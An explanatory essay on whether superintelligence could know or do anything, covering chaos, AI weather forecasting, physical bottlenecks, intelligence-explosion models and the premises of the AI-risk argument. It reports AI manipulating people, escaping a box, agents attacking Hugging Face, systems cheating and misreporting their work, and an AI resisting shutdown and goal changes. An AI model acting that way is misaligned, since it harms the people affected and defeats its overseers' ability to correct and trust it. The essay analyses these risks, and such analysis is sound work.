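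The evidence for whole brains is less clear. Recordings of electrical activity show chaos during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal activity show chaos or noise. Heninger and Johnson thought it "likely" that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but only "plausible" that some human abilities depend on the brain amplifying uncertainty from the scale of atoms. Parts of *Chaos in Humans* are worded more confidently. For example, it concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a brain, although it accepts on the same page that much human behaviour is predictable.

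These findings are relevant to the fear that a superintelligence could make anyone do anything. One way to manipulate people would be to build a detailed simulation of a person's brain, test many messages on it and send the one that worked best. According to AI Impacts, errors in the chaotic activity of nerve cells typically grow so fast that such a simulation would stop matching the real brain in less than a second. Controlling the brain directly would require constant corrections, perhaps at the scale of atoms. AI Impacts concluded that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers on AI assume. It acknowledged that it had not examined the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, which would be an obvious check.

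The argument from chaos theory counts against perfect control of a chosen person, but it has little bearing on ordinary manipulation, which doesn't require simulating the victim's brain. A fraudster who sends a million messages needs to know only that some people will reply, and chaos often leaves that kind of statistical prediction intact. A manipulator can also watch how someone reacts and change tactics. Experiments that measure how well AI systems persuade people are better evidence about this danger than chaos theory.

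### Plans that do not need the unpredictable

AI Impacts describes a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. A machine locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events that nobody else could follow, ending with factories building weapons that kill everyone. Chaos rules out such a plan because the machine could not predict so many steps in such detail.

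But a capable machine would have no reason to choose that plan. In the forum discussion of Heninger and Johnson's argument, several commenters replied that an intelligent planner would look for plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. People do this when they build a house that will keep them warm without knowing next winter's weather. Good pinball players do it too. They catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it rarely enters the part of the table where its path is chaotic.

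Fast corrections can also replace long forecasts. The forum essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which normally swings chaotically. Rapid vibration can hold it upright. A machine can use this kind of control only on systems it can influence, and it must act before errors grow too large.

The essay also argues that if chaos prevented effective planning, it would prevent human planning too, yet people have built cities and travelled to the Moon. Anyone who concludes that a superintelligence could do little better would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. Continued scientific progress makes this hard to believe.

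One commenter imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever and conscientious people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, to illustrate how far AI might exceed human ability. Such an AI could not forecast the weather a year ahead, but it would vastly outperform humanity. This reply doesn't contradict Heninger and Johnson's physics, but it weakens any reassurance readers might take from it.

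Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a more reassuring argument, that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, a human leader with AI advisers might compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thought this unlikely, because the Swedish pattern could mean that leaders also need other skills, such as charisma, and because many things that people do badly do not seem inherently unpredictable.

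### AI weather models and the two-week limit

Weather forecasting is a good place to look for limits on prediction because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Most meteorologists put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how this limit arises in physics-based simulations. Tiny errors grow quickly where warm air rises and moisture condenses, then spread to larger and larger weather systems, reaching even the largest after about two weeks.

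AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of air flow. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), they now outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures while using a tiny fraction of the computation. Some earlier sceptics were wrong about how much data this kind of forecasting requires, and one older estimate was that it would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

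*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenged the two-week limit. The researchers ran the AI model GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the weather that followed. They adjusted the starting conditions slightly and repeated the process until the forecast fitted as well as possible, which reduced the average error at ten days by 86%. They also adjusted 61 forecasts to fit 32 days of weather. In these, skill lasted 27.5 days at the level forecasters usually consider useful, and some skill remained at 33 days.

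The adjustments required knowledge of the weather that the model was supposed to predict, so nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. Vonich and Hakim present the forecasts as proof that such starting conditions exist, but leave open whether anyone could identify those conditions in time. It is also unclear how much the adjustments corrected errors in the weather data and how much they compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When they gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, after four days, so much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast.

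Later research gives another reason for caution. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting conditions of several models, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but much more slowly in standard AI models. The AI models were trained on data that leave out the smallest and fastest processes, where errors grow quickest. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found a similar weakness in four recent AI models, which correctly spread errors to larger scales but struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

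Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested their explanation on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models trained on everything. Results for the real atmosphere were similar. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps stayed skilful for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps stayed skilful for only 2.0 days and its errors grew much faster.

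Ignoring fine detail thus seems to help AI models forecast large weather systems. It also makes them unreliable for estimating how long the real atmosphere stays predictable, because they lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. The two-week figure is approximate. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which reducing today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days, and another in which averages over many forecasts kept some skill for about 23 days. A superintelligence might gain several days or more, but these experiments give no evidence that it could forecast the weather on a particular afternoon a year ahead.

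### Forecasting human events

In forecasting tournaments, participants give probabilities for events in politics, economics and other human affairs, such as election results, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In 2026 an AI system won one such tournament, the Metaculus Cup. The win shows that the system did better than its rivals, but not how close it came to perfect foresight.

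The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60% will score 0.22 on average, while the best possible forecaster will say 70% and score 0.21. Over hundreds of such questions, this small advantage could win a tournament, but the less likely outcome would still happen about three times in ten.

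A further problem is that forecasts of human events, unlike weather forecasts, can change the outcome. A forecast of a market crash can make investors sell, and a forecast of an easy election victory can keep voters at home. A machine could avoid this problem by keeping its predictions private, but it would have to allow for their effects once it published them or acted on them.

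## How quickly thinking could change the physical world

After a machine works out how to cure a disease, somebody still has to make the drug, test it and give it to patients. Better reasoning shortens some of this work much more than the rest. People who imagine an instantly omniscient machine usually treat its answers as if this work were already done.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to estimate the delay. He imagined a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejected both the idea that such a system would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress.

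### Five limiting factors

Amodei lists five things that can slow down even a very intelligent system, one of which is the speed of the outside world. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments often take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence. If a project needs eight three-month animal experiments, and the design of each depends on the previous result, it will take two years however quickly a machine interprets the results.

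Missing data also limits how quickly thinking could change the physical world. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a larger particle accelerator built sooner. The falling apple example has the same problem. In biology, the problem is often the quality of the data rather than the amount. When Amodei measured proteins as a researcher, his data did not show which types of cell they came from.

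Complexity limits what a system can do with the data it has. Amodei gives the examples of chaotic systems and the chemistry of the human body, which is so interconnected that the effects of changing one part are hard to foresee.

Human constraints include the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fears have greatly reduced their impact. The last factor he lists is physical law, which sets limits such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information.

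The human constraints, such as laws and customs, differ from the other four because an AI can ignore them, but it cannot choose to make cells grow faster. Amodei assumes an AI that shares human aims and would not want to harm people or break laws. He accepts that his argument does not cover a misaligned AI, which might skip safety trials. Such an AI would still need equipment and materials, and people might stop it, but regulatory delays are poor evidence of how slowly a dangerous system would act.

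### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists use the term "marginal returns" for the extra output from adding a little more of one input, such as labour, while the others stay the same. An air force with too few planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests thinking about intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

He thinks the returns in biology are high. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but nobody realised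 for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes.

CRISPR is a good example of a delay that better thinking could have shortened. But it was chosen with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many similar discoveries remain to be made, though Amodei guesses that there are hundreds.

He concludes that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He says this progress might include curing most cancers and doubling the human lifespan. He is open to a thousand years of progress in the same period, but "very skeptical" that a hundred years could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat some of them to learn things they cannot deduce.

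Amodei acknowledges that these figures are guesses, and his company profits from high expectations of AI. Even so, his forecast leaves years between the arrival of powerful AI and its main results in medicine. Confirming those results could take even longer. He notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not know it yet, because nobody would have had time to live that long.

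### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows how much a slow step limits the whole process. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here *p* is the share of the original time that can be sped up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of which are clinical trials. If AI speeds up only the other four years, *p*, the share of the work that gets faster, is 0.4. Doing that work ten times faster reduces the four years to about five months and the total to 6.4 years. Doing it a hundred times faster reduces the total to 6.04 years. With unlimited speed, *p/s* becomes zero and the drug still takes six years, so the formula gives an overall speedup of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

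Making the whole process ten times faster would require the slow part to take no more than a tenth of the original time. Amodei argues that clinical trials could be much shorter. They are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a benefit. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by only a few months and has serious side effects. When a treatment works very well, its benefit shows up sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He expects that a highly effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year, which would be a tenfold gain in the example.

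The vaccines were a favourable case, however. A vaccine trial must wait until enough unvaccinated participants have caught the disease, which happens quickly in a pandemic. A trial of a drug that prevents dementia has to wait much longer, even if the drug works perfectly.

The formula also describes only one project. If researchers developed a hundred drugs at once, each would still take six years, but all hundred could be ready by then. Parallel work can therefore produce far more progress in a decade without making the first result arrive any sooner. This is why Amodei can expect a century's worth of progress in biology within ten years but not within a single year.

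### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slower still. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they think people should expect it to spread much as earlier technologies did and should treat it as a tool they can control.

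"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI changes the economy into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into useful products. Individuals and companies then adopt the products, and diffusion is the wider spread of their use, sometimes after changes to organisations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden improvement in AI methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

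People who expect AI to change the physical world slowly use electrification as their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed electric power in their existing buildings gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers. Companies had to discover these arrangements by experiment.

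The need for safety also slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road. Learning which economic policies and drugs work is slow for a similar reason, since testing them means experimenting on people.

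A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This was a strong clue in the test data, but a tool meant to warn doctors before they recognise sepsis cannot rely on it. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt new systems cautiously.

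Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between having access to AI and relying on it. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after those models came out. Use has grown since these figures were collected, but they still show that many people can have access to a capability without using it.

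The historical evidence is strongest for changes that require many people to work differently. It is weaker for a system that can act on its own, without waiting for factory owners to adopt it. Past delays also include the time people spent looking for good ideas. A superintelligence might have designed an efficient electric factory much sooner, but someone would still have had to build it and persuade the owners that it would be profitable.

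### Ways around the slow steps

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument holds even if AI methods improve at unlimited speed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to invalidate any calculation of what AI cannot do. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI, so a better design would not remove them. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

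A capable machine could deal with outside obstacles by running many experiments at once, or by paying or persuading people to do work it could not do itself. Amodei imagines AI directing laboratory staff as a senior scientist directs students. Extra staff help when there are too few workers, but they cannot make a cell culture grow faster.

Redesigning the slow step can achieve more, because it reduces the 1 − p in the formula. Amodei suggests that AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold already predicts the shapes of proteins, and its predictions can often replace laboratory work that used to take months or years. But AlphaFold had to learn from protein structures that scientists had spent decades determining by experiment.

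Someone who expects a superintelligence to change the world within days would need to show that a slow step could have a substitute and that the substitute would be quick to build and check. A computer model of the human body might eventually replace many drug trials, but people would first need to compare its predictions with what happened to real patients. Records of past trials could provide part of that comparison, but they would not cover an entirely new kind of drug.

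Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI that became exceptionally good at tasks with fast feedback, such as programming, might develop general skills that let it master other fields with little practice. If this happened, the long period of trial and error that self-driving cars needed would be a poor guide to later systems. The work itself would still take time, as in the drug example.

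The argument for slow change has a different gap, because people's past failure to find a faster way does not prove that there isn't one. Proving that a project must take ten years would require ruling out every alternative, including ones nobody has thought of. This is possible when the limit is a law of physics, but very difficult when it is a method or an institution. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by denying that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves. For example, they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The AI victory in the 2026 Metaculus Cup counts somewhat against this, though their prediction was mainly about trained teams with tools of their own.

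A transformation that takes decades could still be dangerous or unlike any earlier one. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI resembles past technologies.

### Software

The delay between an answer and a result can be shortest in software, because a program can be copied and tested without new equipment. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that converting its 535,496 lines of Zig would take a small team a year, but he did it in 11 days using Anthropic's Claude.

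That is about 33 times faster. Four groups of 16 Claude instances worked in parallel and at their peak wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two other instances were told to look for mistakes in each piece of code. The new version came to more than a million lines, which would take about 13 hours to write at the peak rate. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code actually took about two days, and none of it worked at first. Fixing about 1,600 errors that stopped the program from building took another 12 hours, and much of the remaining time was spent getting it to pass Bun's tests.

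Within minutes of the start, some of the parallel instances were running commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work, and Sumner had to change their instructions. He also supervised the process for most of the 11 days.

The task suited AI unusually well because the old program already did what the new one was supposed to do, and an existing set of tests with about a million checks could quickly reveal differences. Developers designing a new product have no earlier version or ready-made tests to check it against. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its public release, so this is a company's account of its own product.

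Even in this case, releasing the software took longer than writing it. Anthropic began using the Rust version of Bun in its own programming tool on 17 June, about a month after the 11 days of work. Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence of this on his own computer. But on 19 July the latest standard release of Bun was still the one from 12 May, although a preview of the Rust version was available.

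Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap across many software projects. AI tools increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases became 1.3 times faster, the bottleneck formula would give a *p* of about 0.36, so coding would account for a little over a third of the time needed to produce a release. This estimate is rough because it uses the study's highest figure for coding, and developers may have used some of the time they saved for other things. Still, it fits programmers' everyday experience, since they also have to decide what to build, review it and fix what goes wrong.

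An attacker can skip most of those steps, since an attack on a computer network needs no customers or approval. OpenAI reported that a large group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI did not identify the agents until a week after the attack ended.

### Laboratory work

There is less evidence about physical work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with practical laboratory tasks. The novices with AI did not outperform the others by more than chance could explain, though the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

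The trial is good evidence against the belief that anyone with a chatbot could already do the work of a trained biologist. It is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do with experienced staff or laboratory robots. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Practical skill may partly explain the result. Written instructions can tell a beginner what to do with a pipette or a dish of cells, but handling them reliably takes practice, and a beginner may not notice a mistake and so can't tell the AI about it.

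## Whether superintelligence could appear overnight

The belief that superintelligence will appear overnight comes from the possibility that a machine could improve its own software. Software can change much faster than factories or medical treatments, so such a machine could avoid many of the delays that hold up a new drug. In the popular version, familiar from films, a machine becomes self-aware one evening and is more intelligent than any human by morning. Specialists have discussed a related idea since the 1960s, though not always on such a short timescale.

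### Good, Bostrom and the speed of takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) called the runaway improvement he expected an "intelligence explosion." In the passage where he introduced the term, he did not say how long the explosion would take.

*Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes, summarises the timescales Bostrom gave in his 2014 book for "takeoff", the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost". He thought a slow takeoff was possible but urged readers to take the faster ones seriously.

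One of his reasons doesn't depend on self-improvement. Following Yudkowsky, he suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, a machine improving at a steady rate might spend a long time below the human range and then pass through it quickly, which people would see as a sudden change.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on a shared blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could find a way for its machine to improve itself and quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that competing organisations would copy and trade, so no one machine would get far ahead. He still expected change to be fast. In an article from the same year, he suggested that intelligent machines might let the world economy double in a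 week to a month. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later framed the central question as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a mind gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

### The condition for an explosion

*Superintelligence 6* also gives Bostrom's equation for takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

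Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows at a constant rate. The doublings speed up only if each gain in ability speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down.

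*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the intelligence explosion I. J. Good thought certain might not happen, because new ideas may become harder to find. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If designing machines is similar, and the rate of improvement grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, then a machine that never stops improving itself would have intelligence roughly proportional to T log T after time T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth.

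*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) makes the most prominent recent case for taking such an explosion seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Only a few thousand people do this research at the leading companies. If AI systems became as good as expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

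Chan and colleagues express the condition for an intelligence explosion in terms of r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. Suppose AI does all the research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run on the same chips. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the larger workforce more than makes up for the problems getting harder, and slows if r is below 1. They cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but these come from limited data on a period when people did the work.

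François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, argued against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries, yet its progress has been roughly steady. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a mind cannot improve itself much in isolation. Within weeks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, published a rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

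The history of research supports part of Chollet's argument. In fields from farming to computer chips, maintaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. But the number of researchers in the United States grew a hundredfold over seventy years. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would expand an AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. Past research is therefore good evidence that problems get harder, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers grew that fast.

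### A worked example

Suppose that the first doubling of an AI system's ability takes 12 months and that each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third about 7.7, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

The sum is finite although the number of doublings is infinite. On paper, ability becomes infinite after five years.

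| Doublings completed | Total gain | Time since the start | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 12 months | 9.6 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 40 months | 3.9 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 54 months | 39 days |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 59 months | 4 days |
| 27 | about 134 million-fold | 4 days before month 60 | 21 hours |

This is the most explosive kind of growth, yet it still takes years. Ability does leap overnight near the end, but only after it has grown more than 100-million-fold.

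The whole process could take days only if the first doubling were very short. The total time is a/(1 − q), where *a* is the time for the first doubling and *q* is the ratio between each doubling time and the one before. With q = 0.8, a total of one week requires a first doubling of about 34 hours, some 260 times faster than in the example. Making the later doublings shrink faster would not be enough, because the first doubling in the example takes 12 months by itself. Someone who expects a takeoff within days therefore has to explain why the first doubling would be so quick, or count only the end of a much longer process.

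In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes a similar series that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. Computer speeds were then doubling every two years. If AI took over the research behind this trend, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast and halve the time to the next one. The doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, for a total of four years.

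Ord argues that ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time for one pass around the loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks quickly towards zero. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of passes fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. In the first example, suppose each pass brings one doubling and cannot take less than a month. The minimum makes no difference until month 56, after which ability doubles once a month. By month 60 ability has grown about 65,000-fold, an enormous but finite increase. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes in the infinite version. Researchers use such curves to describe part of the process and expect some limit to stop ability from becoming infinite.

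It is also unclear what would be doubling. Many of these models track how efficiently AI software uses computing power, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Ord notes that they therefore describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. A thousand times as many researchers of the same quality could do a great deal, but they would not be a thousand times more intelligent. Real systems could also become more intelligent, however, so Ord suggests treating these models as something of a lower bound.

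### What slows the loop

Training is the most obvious delay. According to Chan and colleagues, training a leading model can take three months or more, so a 12-hour night is less than 1% of such a run. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model with further training or better surrounding software. More efficient methods can also reduce the training needed to reach the same ability. These shortcuts speed up the loop, but nobody knows how much they can improve AI without a new model.

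Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while experiments took the rest. If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a thousandth of the computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues say that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear whether they must, because researchers can sometimes use small experiments to predict how a large model will perform.

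AI may also speed up some parts of the research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two methods, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half the computing power, then even if AI reduced one method's share to zero, the total would only fall by half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt" and think is likely.

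Checking the work takes time too. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. A reckless company could skip some checks to save time, so human review is not a dependable limit on the speed of an intelligence explosion.

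Even a rapid intelligence explosion might not produce a machine better than people at everything. AI can test a change to a program in seconds, but testing a new idea in biology may take months of laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate first. This could produce a system that is superhuman at programming and mathematics while progress in other fields remains slow, unless it discovers a much better general way of learning.

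### What the measurements show

Anthropic reported that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude did the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

If a 26% share of the work had taken 26% of the total time and now took none, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, according to the bottleneck formula. It would not be 26 times faster than with a 1% share. This fits another Anthropic finding, from September 2026, that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration.

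Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. They also assumed r is 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if the extra 4.5 points at least double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

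They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude had made them about four times as productive, which matches 9% growth compounded 16 times. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, so each pass through the loop would produce a smaller gain than the one before.

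The survey figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, so the true effect is probably even further below the threshold. But the result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8% and the survey figure would just exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point appears to be growing. The calculation gives some reason to think a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but it cannot show how far away one is.

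Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. They estimate that progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months if AI research were fully automated, r stayed at the levels they cite and no other bottleneck appeared. This is three times as fast as the worked example, which takes 54 months, but it would still take months or years from a level of automation that AI has not reached.

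Forecasts vary widely and concern different events. In a 2025 study by the research organisation METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in AI's effective computing power would become three times faster by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Such an AI might still take months to build that successor.

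### Which versions of "overnight" are mistaken

Mathematically, explosive growth need not be quick, as the 60-month series shows. Treating every "intelligence explosion" as an overnight event also misrepresents most of the research. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* reports that 53% of machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey thought an explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster over less than five years. Chan and colleagues use the term for years of progress compressed into months or less.

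Whether such a compression will happen is disputed, because it depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. A takeoff within days is also disputed, and is much less likely on present evidence. The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd", because science and engineering do not work on such timescales. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks, partly because nobody has established a meaningful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability. The lack of a proven minimum leaves the possibility open, but it is not evidence that takeoff would be that fast. Today's systems could surpass everyone overnight only if they could improve greatly without a new training run or lengthy experiments.

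Even a takeoff lasting years might not give everyone plenty of warning. Field (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems most capable of coding and research for internal use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A system that had improved for a year inside a company could therefore seem to appear overnight when the public first saw it.

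Even people inside the company developing the AI might not recognise self-amplifying improvement in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which AI self-improvement can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be rapid without self-amplification. In the worked example, ability has grown only about 17-fold after three years, 60% of the way through.

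## How much of the case for AI risk depends on unlimited ability

Someone who learns that no machine could know everything might conclude that superintelligence could not be dangerous. Whether this follows depends on how much ability the argument for AI risk requires. Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a more pessimistic version to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

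### The argument step by step

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of Bostrom and similar writers. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The six premises they give between them require different amounts of AI ability.

1. Someone will build a superintelligence. By definition this requires an advantage over people, but not unlimited ability.
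2. The machine will pursue goals. This requires no advantage, since even a weak chess program behaves as if it wants to win.
3. Its developers will fail to give it the goals they intend. This depends on the limits of human engineering rather than on the machine's ability.
4. Almost any goal will give it reasons to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. It needs only enough foresight to recognise that it cannot achieve anything once people have switched it off.
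5. It will defeat people who try to stop it. An advantage over them could be enough.
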